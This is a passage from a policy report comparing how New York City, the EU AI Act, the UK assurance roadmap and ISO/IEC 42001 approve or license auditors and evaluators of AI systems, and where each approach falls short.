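DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants often don't know that software has screened them, and an employer that ignores the law won't tell them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement “ineffective”, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations,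 while DCWP had found one.

This gap suggests that DCWP could have caught many more violations under the existing law. But employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, which made DCWP's job harder. The Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, says that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

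DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI Consulting sells these audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still described the same basic duties for employers: a yearly audit, public results and notices.

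### Which of these failures a licence could have prevented

A licence for auditors would not have made more employers commission audits, or made DCWP look for missing audits. To get more employers to commission them, Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. A licence would not have improved the measure either. In the example with 200 applicants, even an excellent auditor has to report a ratio of 1. The auditor could add a warning, because the required calculations are only a minimum.

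Licensing might have prevented some of the worst audits. Unlike METR's time horizon, the impact ratio has a correct answer, so an examiner could give would-be auditors a table of applicants and mark their results. This would probably have led to fewer audits with impossible ratios above 1. But the exam would mostly test arithmetic and careful reading of the rules. It wouldn't show whether an auditor can judge if a data set is good enough to support a conclusion. The city had no standard for test data, so an examiner would have had no basis for marking that judgement. The city could deal with the crudest cases more simply by banning random scores.

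The city got audits quickly by accepting uneven quality. Within a month of the start of enforcement, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, 14 from employers and five from vendors. These would almost certainly have come later if the city had first had to design an examination and license enough auditors. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for New York jobs to comply, but this helps applicants only if the people who now screen them are fairer than the tools.

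The audits could also have helped auditors develop a better method, but the city made them hard to compare. Employers post the reports on their own websites in whatever format they like, and neither research team found a central collection run by DCWP. Some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and her five colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the reports and extracting the numbers. They recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator in a standard, machine-readable format and keep the old ones available. This would give New York something close to the register that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2022.

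## The European Union: official assessors waiting for technical standards

New York City wrote a measure into its rules and let almost anyone apply it. The European Union's AI Act instead creates official assessors, who need a government's approval, and leaves the details of what they measure to technical standards, most of which are late.

### How EU product law approves assessors

The AI Act borrows its system from EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers set broad requirements, for instance that a toy for toddlers must not have parts they could choke on. Standards organisations then set the details, such as how small a part is too small and how hard a tester should pull on a teddy bear's eye. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested a standard and is satisfied with the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer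 that follows a harmonised standard of this kind gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

Manufacturers can check many products themselves, but an outside assessor, called a notified body, must check the others. The assessor applies to an authority in its own country, which examines it, designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. For compulsory outside checks, this designation works like a licence, because only notified bodies may carry them out.

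The EU's 2009 toy safety directive lets a manufacturer check its own toy if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. If it hasn't, or if no such standards exist, a notified body must examine the toy. This is sensible for toys, because an unusual design that the standards don't cover should get an independent check, and a toy laboratory can draw on decades of standards for similar toys.

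### What a notified body has to show

Article 31 of the AI Act lists the requirements an assessor must meet to be designated. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the changes that came into force in July 2026 and shows none to Article 31.

Much of the list concerns conduct. A notified body must be independent of the provider (the company that puts the AI system on the market under its own name), the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing or marketing high-risk AI systems, and the body can't sell consultancy that might conflict with its judgement. It also needs liability insurance, suitable cybersecurity and procedures for keeping information confidential.

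Article 31 is vaguer about competence. The body must permanently have enough staff with “experience and knowledge” of the relevant types of AI system, of data and of the Act's requirements. It must also take part in writing standards or keep up to date with them. An authority can look at diplomas and past projects, but the article sets no test for the staff to pass. An authority would struggle to devise one for much of AI evaluation, as METR's three scores for the same model suggest.

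An assessor can support its application with an accreditation certificate or with other documents. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object to the designation if the assessor has a certificate, and two months if it relies on other documents. The European Commission's *Article 32* adds that an assessor that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to satisfy Article 31, so the EU uses standards to approve assessors as well as products.

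Since July 2026 the Act has also had a list of codes for the types of AI system that a body may assess, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. A body that wanted to assess software that reads emotions from video would probably apply for AIB 0203, for emotion recognition, and AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. The codes should stop a body whose staff know only credit scoring from assessing face recognition. But one code, AIH 0401, covers “other emerging AI technologies”, including agents. A national authority can therefore certify that a body is competent to assess agents while the government institutes that test agents together are still working out how to test them.

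### When a biometric system needs an outside assessor

The AI Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in certain regulated products, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics. Chapter III, Section 2 sets the requirements for the systems themselves, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

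Under Article 40, a provider that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, as a toymaker is. As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications. It may do this if, for example, the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable harmonised standard in place or expected within a reasonable time. A provider that doesn't follow the common specifications has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

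Article 43(1) then decides who checks biometric systems, meaning remote identification of people, sorting them into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition.

| Situation | Who assesses the biometric system |
|---|---|
| The provider has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications | The provider itself or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist | A notified body |
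| Harmonised standards exist, but the provider has applied only part of them or none | A notified body |
| Common specifications exist in place of standards, but the provider has not applied them | A notified body |
| The Commission has cited a standard with a restriction | A notified body, for the restricted part |

Suppose a company wants to sell software that judges from viewers' faces whether they are enjoying an advert. If harmonised standards covered all the requirements and the company had applied them, it could assess the software itself. If no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, it must go to a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a plain-language guide to the article, explains the rule the same way.

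For biometric systems, then, an outside assessor is compulsory when no standard exists, which is when the assessor has least to assess against. It is also compulsory when a provider ignores an existing standard, but the assessor can then at least compare the provider's solution with that standard. Without a standard, the assessor has to work from the Act itself, and Article 15 requires an “appropriate” level of accuracy without giving a number. Suppose the advert software recognises the right emotion in 80 percent of actors' posed faces, 62 percent of ordinary viewers' faces and 50 percent of the faces of viewers over 70. Without breaking any rule, one notified body might find this good enough for market research, while another might reject the software because of the older viewers, or because it doubts that anyone can read enjoyment from a face at all.

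The provider can also choose its notified body. If two bodies interpret "appropriate" differently, the provider has a reason to pick the more lenient one, much as banks could pick lenient credit rating agencies before 2008. There are some protections against this. The authority that designated a body must investigate if it has good reason to think the body is failing, and can suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can open its own investigation into a body's competence. All the bodies must take part in a coordination group, where they could agree on a common interpretation.

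Notified bodies at least have a legal route to the access that other evaluators struggle to get. The procedure in Annex VII entitles them to the provider's training and test data when they need it for the assessment. If a body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model.

Two groups of systems follow different rules. If a police, immigration or asylum authority will use a biometric system, a public supervisor acts as the notified body. If the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for any compulsory outside assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays, but seems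 to have less chance to shop around because the Commission assigns the work.

For all the other uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists. Hiring software that needs a yearly independent audit in New York therefore needs no outside assessment under the AI Act, although the provider must meet many more requirements. The Commission can require outside assessment for these uses too, but must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

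### Which standards exist at the end of 2026

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards, and their joint committee JTC 21 is responsible for those on AI. In July 2026 they published EN 18286, their first standard to support the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said that the standard “changes everything”.

EN 18286 changes rather little for the makers of biometric systems. It is a quality management standard that sets out how a provider should organise the development of its AI systems, control them over their lifetime and document the work, much as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 does for the management of AI in general. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which covers the provider's organisation. Whether a provider may assess its own biometric system depends instead on standards for the requirements in Section 2, which cover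 the system itself, so a company that fully follows EN 18286 still has to go to a notified body.

Annex VII requires the notified body to assess both the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. The notified body can now use EN 18286 as an agreed standard for assessing quality management, but EN 18286 doesn't specify how accurate the advert software should be.

A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and cited it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This took about three months for EN 18286, which was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica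 la primera norma armonizada*.

A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 under development. The published ones include technical reports, which set no requirements, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The committee has not yet finished its standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

JTC 21 is late by every official timetable. A timeline from the Council of the European Union shows that the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The final Act was not published until July 2024, so the committee spent its first year working from a draft law. In 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, providers would have had almost no time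 to apply the standards. According to the timeline, some standards were already expected to slip to the last months of 2026.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Normally they circulate a draft to their national members and the public for comment (the enquiry stage), revise it, and then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well and deal with the comments in the next version. This could save months, but a first version could then carry legal weight while known objections to it are unanswered, and notified bodies would have to treat it as settled.

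Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman reports that the complainant in the case had earlier pressed the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. The range of experts matters because deciding how accurate emotion recognition must be for older people is partly political, and this system leaves that decision to a technical committee.

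### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

In the explanations reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers mainly blamed the delay on the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance, and on the late appointment of national authorities. A country without a working authority can't designate notified bodies, so the assessors were behind schedule as well as the standards.

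The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them, so authorities can approve assessors before the technical standards are ready. The Omnibus also makes approval easier for bodies that already assess other products, such as medical devices. These bodies can assess the AI in those products if an authority has checked their independence and competence to do so, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This should prevent a shortage of assessors for AI in products, but it helps less with biometrics, where older product laws have not created a supply of assessors.

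Supporters of the delay think it sensible to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties begin, an aim described in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. If the duties had started on time, every new biometric system would have needed a notified body, and each body would have had to interpret the Act on its own. The results might have been as uneven as New York's audits, but with the authority of an official certificate. Because a certificate from any notified body is valid across the EU, one lenient body could have done a lot of damage.

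On the other reading, the delay leaves people without the AI Act's high-risk protections because a committee was slow, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. The shortage of assessors can't explain the delay for hiring or credit scoring, because providers of those systems never needed an outside assessor. They could have assessed themselves against the text of the Act, as they will have to in December 2027 if the standards are still missing. The better argument for delay in those cases is that thousands of companies would have had to interpret vague requirements at considerable cost, and might have had to start again once the standards arrived.

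The exemption for older systems makes the gap longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, having a single unit on the market is enough. If the company in the example sells its first copy of the advert software on 1 December 2027, it can go on selling the same version for years without any assessment, while a competitor that launches a day later needs one. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private buyers. The original Act had the same exemption, but the Omnibus extends it to products launched during the extra 16 months. The delay in the standards may justify starting the duties later, but it isn't a reason to keep a system exempt once the standards exist.

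The delay could reward slow standard-setting, depending on how the EU sets the dates. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the present dates. Companies with experts on the committee would have gained time for every month the standards were late, up to those dates. Parliament and the member states kept the dates and dropped the condition. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that the deadlines now apply whether or not the standards are ready.

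If the dates are fixed, Article 43(1) gives biometric companies a reason to want the standards finished, because without them they must pay a notified body. That incentive weakens if the companies expect another postponement. The EU has already moved the dates once because the standards were late, and a company that wanted a second delay would have little reason to hurry the committee. There is no evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled on purpose, and the subject is difficult enough to explain much of the lateness.

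The delay also deprives assessors of practice. Notified bodies that started work in 2026 would have assessed real biometric systems and could have shared what they learned with JTC 21, since Article 31 requires them to follow or join in its work. Their confidentiality duties would have kept most of the detail from the public, whereas New York makes employers post their reports. Once a full set of standards exists, biometric providers can stop using notified bodies, so assessors may then get less of this work than before.

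### General-purpose models: qualified evaluators without official approval

General-purpose AI models fall under a separate part of the Act, in which notified bodies play no role. Providers of the most capable ones must test them for systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. According to the Omnibus recitals, codes of this kind give no presumption of conformity, but a provider can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

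Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. An evaluator counts as adequately qualified if it has significant expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security, and agrees to protect commercial secrets where necessary. No authority examines or designates evaluators, so in practice the company judges whether one qualifies, though the AI Office can question that judgement when it supervises the company.

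METR would probably qualify to evaluate some of these risks. But the definition only covers who the evaluator is, so it would not help anyone decide which of METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol to believe. It also favours experienced evaluators over newcomers.

The Code requires a developer to start looking for external evaluators early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 working days. If it still can't find anyone suitable, it may go ahead without an external evaluation, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It can also skip the external evaluation if the model is similar in safety to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

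Under the Code, a developer can release a general-purpose model even if it finds no qualified evaluator, whereas under Article 43(1) a biometric system that needs a notified body can't lawfully go on sale without one once the duties apply. The Code's approach is practical, since a strict rule could hold up every new model while a few evaluators worked through the queue. But the developer sets the terms of the search and decides whether a candidate is good enough, so a developer that wants to avoid an outside test has some room to run a search that finds no one. The AI Office could limit this by asking who applied and why the developer turned them down.

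Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can also bypass the developer's choice of evaluator and evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to judge compliance when the developer's information isn't enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, who must have up-to-date expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work accurately and objectively. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses. Its experts would therefore not depend on an agreement like the one between METR and OpenAI, but they would still have to choose their own method.

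## The United Kingdom: certifying people before processes or firms

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act, so many British companies that hire an outside evaluator do so by choice. The government wants more companies to hire one. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for improving the quality of evaluators' work. DSIT considered whether to approve individual evaluators, the procedures they use or the firms they work for, and decided to start with individuals.

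The UK government estimates that the country's AI assurance companies added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024 and employ roughly 12,500 people. It thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcome the barriers to adopting AI, but this is a rough forecast. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement by BCS, the professional body for computing, repeats the £18.8 billion figure but also quotes a director of techUK, the technology trade association, who says the market could grow six-fold, to about £6 billion.

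The government knew much less about the quality of the work. Officials found it difficult to judge the existing certificates, none of which came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Even a careful evaluator who relied on one of these tools could mislead a client.

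### Three routes to approval

Suppose a firm audits hiring software for bias. If the UK certified or registered individuals, each auditor would have to show she has the right skills. If it certified processes, an outside body would approve the firm's procedure for a bias audit, including which data it requests and what it calculates. If it accredited firms, UKAS would examine whether the firm as a whole works competently, impartially and consistently.

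The government thought that approving individuals had the most potential in the near term. Firms could show clients that their staff were qualified, and newcomers would know which courses were worth paying for. The government distinguished certification, which usually follows training, from registration, in which an industry authority assesses the skills and experience a person already has. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council as a model, which has a general standard of competence for people in cybersecurity and defines specialisms within it.

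A professional certificate needs courses and qualifications behind it, and few exist for AI assurance. The boundary between the new profession and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work is also unclear. The government concluded that it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body and a binding standard.

Certifying processes would make audits more consistent and let customers know what they were buying. A certificate based on an international standard might also help British firms sell abroad. But the government warned that certification can be slow and expensive, especially for small firms. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided it costs too much. AI evaluators also combine several processes differently for each client, so it isn't obvious what a certifier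 should approve.

The government's most important objection was that best practice is still emerging, so a certificate may imply “consensus where it does not exist”. The certified procedure also stays fixed while practice improves. Suppose a certifier had approved a firm's bias audit that used New York's median comparison, and the firm then noticed the comparison's flaws. The firm would have to get a new procedure approved or give up its certificate to switch to a better measure. Meanwhile, its clients would take the certificate as a sign that experts agree on the median.

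Accreditation by UKAS would give firms a respected mark and a place in a public directory. The government did not rely on it yet because UKAS could base its decisions on only a few, narrow standards. AI assurance firms also do such different work that common requirements would be hard to write. The government thought certifying how a firm manages its work was the most feasible version in the near term, and UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems.

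ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, points out in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that AI evaluators can already apply ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work. It adds that people disagree about whether this is enough for AI.

### What an auditor needs to know

To decide what a certificate should cover, DSIT studied the skills AI auditors need with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. They found that every auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, law and ethics, and the client's sector. Auditors who test systems need more technical knowledge, while those who examine a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills. All auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

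The institute also found that firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses cost too much or teach too little of practical use. Official descriptions of other occupations already include the skills an AI auditor needs, but no single description covers them all. The overlap makes a skills framework easier to write, because other professions already know how to test people on statistics or risk management. But passing separate exams in statistics and law doesn't show that someone can turn a legal requirement into a test.

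Interviews for *Going pro?*, by Groves and colleagues, suggest a difficulty with certifying individuals first. The 15 interviewees broadly agreed that evaluators need technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but they thought that hardly anyone would have all three in depth and that teams do the work best.

A hospital might want someone to evaluate software that reads chest X-rays. A statistician can measure how often the software misses a tumour, a lawyer can check the rules on medical devices, and a radiologist can say which mistakes would hurt patients. Even if all three held certificates, the hospital would not know whether the evaluation firm had assigned all of them to the work, or whether they understood each other. An accreditor could check this, because accreditation covers the firm. It could also check whether managers can weaken a report to keep a client happy, which an employee's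 personal certificate does little to prevent.

### What the government chose, and what exists so far

The government decided to bring together a consortium to prepare for a profession of AI evaluators. In its first year, the group would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and list the information that evaluators need from their clients. Certification could follow, probably starting with auditors, whose work the government considers relatively mature. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new ways of evaluating AI.

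The consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. BCS leads it. The other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK runs an industry advisory group. The group's job is to speak for the companies that build, buy and use AI, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

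BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* gives more detail on the first year's work. The code of ethics should come with a process for registration, and BCS thinks people will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register. The consortium will also consider whether the profession should eventually use certification or registration, and how to make British qualifications acceptable in the EU and the US.

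The register could therefore open before anyone has decided how to test competence. If people can join by signing the code, their entry will show that they have promised to behave well, but not that they are skilled. It would still be useful to a client who wants somebody to complain to.

The list of information may be the most practical of the three products. Some evaluators need access to a model's inner workings or training data, while others need only documents about how the company manages the system. Clients worry about revealing trade secrets and sometimes don't know what an evaluator can reasonably request. An agreed list would let an auditor show a reluctant client, like many of those in New York, that a request is normal, although the client could still refuse. The government says only that it will explore ways to put such practices into effect.

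None of these products seems to be finished. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting in September, described work on all three as underway and noted that the field still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a later paper, called delivery of the roadmap "well underway" but didn't mention a finished code or framework. The consortium's first year runs until the middle of 2027, so it isn't late.

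The largest sum so far has gone to NPL, the UK's national measurement laboratory. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official contract notice, shows an award of £10.5 million before tax for a new centre that will run from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded the contract without competition because it saw no reasonable alternative to NPL on technical grounds.

According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, the centre is part of the £11 million fund. It is unclear how much applicants can expect. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only £500,000 remains for them. The government had promised to open the first round of applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise “as it opens for applications”.

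It makes sense to give the money to a measurement laboratory. National measurement institutes help other laboratories check their instruments against reliable reference values, and much of AI evaluation lacks such values. DSIT wants the centre to develop performance measures, particularly for highly capable AI, and to help companies check that their evaluation tools work. NPL could improve the science a good deal, but some choices, such as how to score cheating, are not purely scientific.

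The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most capable models, works mainly on this side of the plan. techUK describes it and NPL as the anchors of the measurement work, and *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reports that the centre will bring the institute together with regulators and industry. The institute is not a founding member of the consortium, though it may be one of the observers, whom BCS does not name. A skills framework written without much help from the institute could suit auditors of hiring software better than testers of frontier models.

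The timing is also awkward, because the consortium should describe a competent evaluator by mid-2027, almost three years before NPL's contract to develop better measures ends.

### Certifying people before the methods are settled

The government's warning about false consensus applies to certifying people as well as processes. An exam on how to evaluate an AI agent needs a marking scheme, and whoever writes it has to decide which methods are right. An advantage of certifying people is that they can still change their methods. An auditor who learns that the median hides bias can use a better measure the next day without asking a certifier. But for the same reason, a client can infer little from her certificate about which method she will use.

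As with licences, the usual reply is that examiners can begin with ethics and independence, and an exam for individuals can also cover general skills. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors took this approach when it started in December 2023. Its founders included Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, Shea Brown of BABL AI and Gemma Galdon-Clavell of Eticas. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reports that the founders planned a code of conduct and training courses, with certification to come later. Several of them acknowledged that different systems need different methods. According to Groves and colleagues, the association offered training and codes of conduct by July 2025.

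Some exam questions would have clear answers. One might describe a software vendor that offers an auditor shares in the company and a contract to repair any faults she finds. She should refuse both, because she would profit from a good result through the shares and from a bad one through the contract. Another might describe a chatbot that answers 9 out of 10 test questions correctly, and a developer who claims that it is right at least 85 percent of the time. The candidate should notice that ten questions are far too few to support the claim, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 98 percent. With 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval would run from about 88 to 92 percent, which would support the claim if the questions were typical of what users ask.

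Examiners can even test candidates on some of the unsettled questions. They could give candidates METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and ask for the model's time horizon. No single figure would be the right answer, but they could fail a candidate who reported the highest figure without mentioning how cheating was counted. A competent evaluator knows which of her choices other experts would dispute and tells the client about them.

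Ethical rules can be controversial too. The association's founders wanted auditors to answer to the public or a regulator and have no financial ties to the company under audit. Taken literally, this would bar auditors from charging the companies they audit, which is how firms like Brown's and Galdon-Clavell's earn money. A workable code needs rules on which ties are acceptable, such as whether an auditor may get half her income from one client. Although a professional body can't make a test of AI agents accurate by adopting it, it can settle this kind of question by choosing a reasonable limit.

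An exam of this kind would keep out some bad evaluators. A code that forbids conclusions without evidence would give clients grounds to complain about someone like the New York auditor who "passed" hiring tools despite lacking demographic data for most applicants. But the exam wouldn't show whether someone can get an AI agent to reveal a dangerous ability.

### Keeping a certificate useful

Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some form of certification or accreditation, but the researchers concluded that it is “not a silver bullet”. One problem is that certifications go out of date. They mention that toxicologists must renew theirs every five years, but an AI evaluator certified five years ago would have qualified before ChatGPT existed.

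They recommend separate tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law, which people can add as their careers develop. Privacy professionals already do something similar, taking a general certificate and then perhaps one in healthcare. Separate tracks would also help with another risk the researchers raise, that someone with a general certificate assumes she is qualified to approve a system in a specialised field such as finance. A certifier could also replace an outdated exam on chatbots without making everyone retake ethics.

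Experienced evaluators may not get certified, since clients already know them. Clients could then come to see a certificate as a sign that its holder is a beginner. The consortium could reduce this risk by recognising practical experience, but it would then need a fair way to assess past work that is often confidential.

The other weakness is enforcement. Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against certified people who break professional norms. The UK's code will be voluntary, so a person who breaks it could leave the register and carry on working. This matters less if clients insist on registration. techUK reports that investors, insurers and purchasing departments increasingly ask for evidence that AI systems have been evaluated, and they could start asking who did the evaluation. If big buyers accepted only registered evaluators, registration would become almost compulsory, and the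 exam would need to be much better than one for an optional certificate.

### Who writes the rules

The organisations preparing the profession have interests in the result. BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the government published its roadmap, and said in its response that its recommendations “feature throughout” the document. BCS now leads the group that will advise on whether to use registration or certification. techUK represents companies that evaluators will examine, including on how much information they should hand over.

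BSI is helping to write the skills framework for evaluators, and because it also sells assessments, it competes with some of them. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI launched three new assessments in October 2026. One tests whether chatbots and similar applications work as intended, and another certifies how companies manage the risks of an AI product.

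There are still good reasons to include these organisations. They have run standards and professional registers before, and a list of information that no developer would agree to share would be of little use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, provides some balance. But because the institute is a member, Groves, who welcomed the consortium at its launch, is now helping with a project that her research might otherwise have judged from outside.

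The people she and her colleagues interviewed mostly wanted a government or a national accreditation scheme to support certification, so that a trusted body could judge quality. One suggested UKAS, which assesses certifiers but doesn't compete with them for clients.

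## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

UKAS already accredits certification bodies to audit companies and certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, the leading international standard for managing AI. These auditors can work without an agreed way to measure AI systems because they examine how a company manages its AI work rather than how its models behave.

The standard dates from 2023 and requires a company to have an AI management system. ISO (2025) defines this as the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives for AI, and the processes for achieving them. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the requirements cover areas such as leadership, risk management, operational controls and continual improvement. They don't set a minimum level of accuracy or safety for a model. *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a vendor's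 guide, likewise says that an audit under the standard doesn't assess whether any model meets a performance benchmark.

### Auditing a medicines chatbot

Auditors who certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001 have to follow two further standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to anyone who certifies any type of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's national accreditor, sets out both clause by clause.

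In the first stage, the auditors read the company's documents, including its AI policy, its risk assessment and a list of the controls it applies. In the second stage, they check whether the company does what it promised in those documents. If its policy requires a pharmacist to review the test results before every release, they might pick three recent releases, ask for the pharmacist's notes and interview her. Because they check only a sample, they can miss problems.

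A missing note would be a nonconformity. If it is minor, the company needs an acceptable plan for fixing it. If it is major, the company has to fix it and the certifier has to confirm the fix before issuing the certificate. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision. Auditors then return at least once a year, and in the third year they reassess the whole management system.

ISO/IEC 42006 also tells auditors to determine whether the management system has achieved its objectives. But the company sets those objectives itself, so two companies with very different safety results can both pass. Suppose company A allows its chatbot to give dangerous advice in at most 1 in 10,000 answers, and its latest test found 8 dangerous answers in 100,000. Company B allows 1 in 100, and its test found 80 in 10,000. B's chatbot gave dangerous advice 100 times as often as A's, but both companies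 assessed their risks, put a manager in charge, kept records and met their own limits.

An auditor could object to B's limit, because she has to make sure that the company has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. If B's assessment treated a fatal dose as a minor inconvenience, she should refuse to accept it. But B might argue that its limit is acceptable because a nurse reads every answer before the patient does. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical limit, so one auditor might reject that argument and another might accept it.

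A third company could have the safest chatbot and still fail certification if one engineer does all the testing and writes nothing down. Failing it is reasonable, because when she leaves, nobody will know whether the next version is safe. A certificate is some evidence that a company would notice a problem and deal with it, but little evidence of how many problems its product has today.

The certifier must state on the certificate that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. The company may advertise that its management system is certified, but not that its chatbot is, a difference that a hurried buyer could easily miss.

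### Who checks the auditors

| Who is under examination | Who examines them | Against which standard |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | A certification body, such as BSI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certification body | An accreditor, such as UKAS | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| The accreditor | Accreditors from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Strict conduct rules bar certification bodies from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from recommending specific solutions to the problems they find. They also can't carry out a client's internal audits under another name, such as "inspection". Anyone who has advised a client on its management system must normally wait two years before taking part in its audit.

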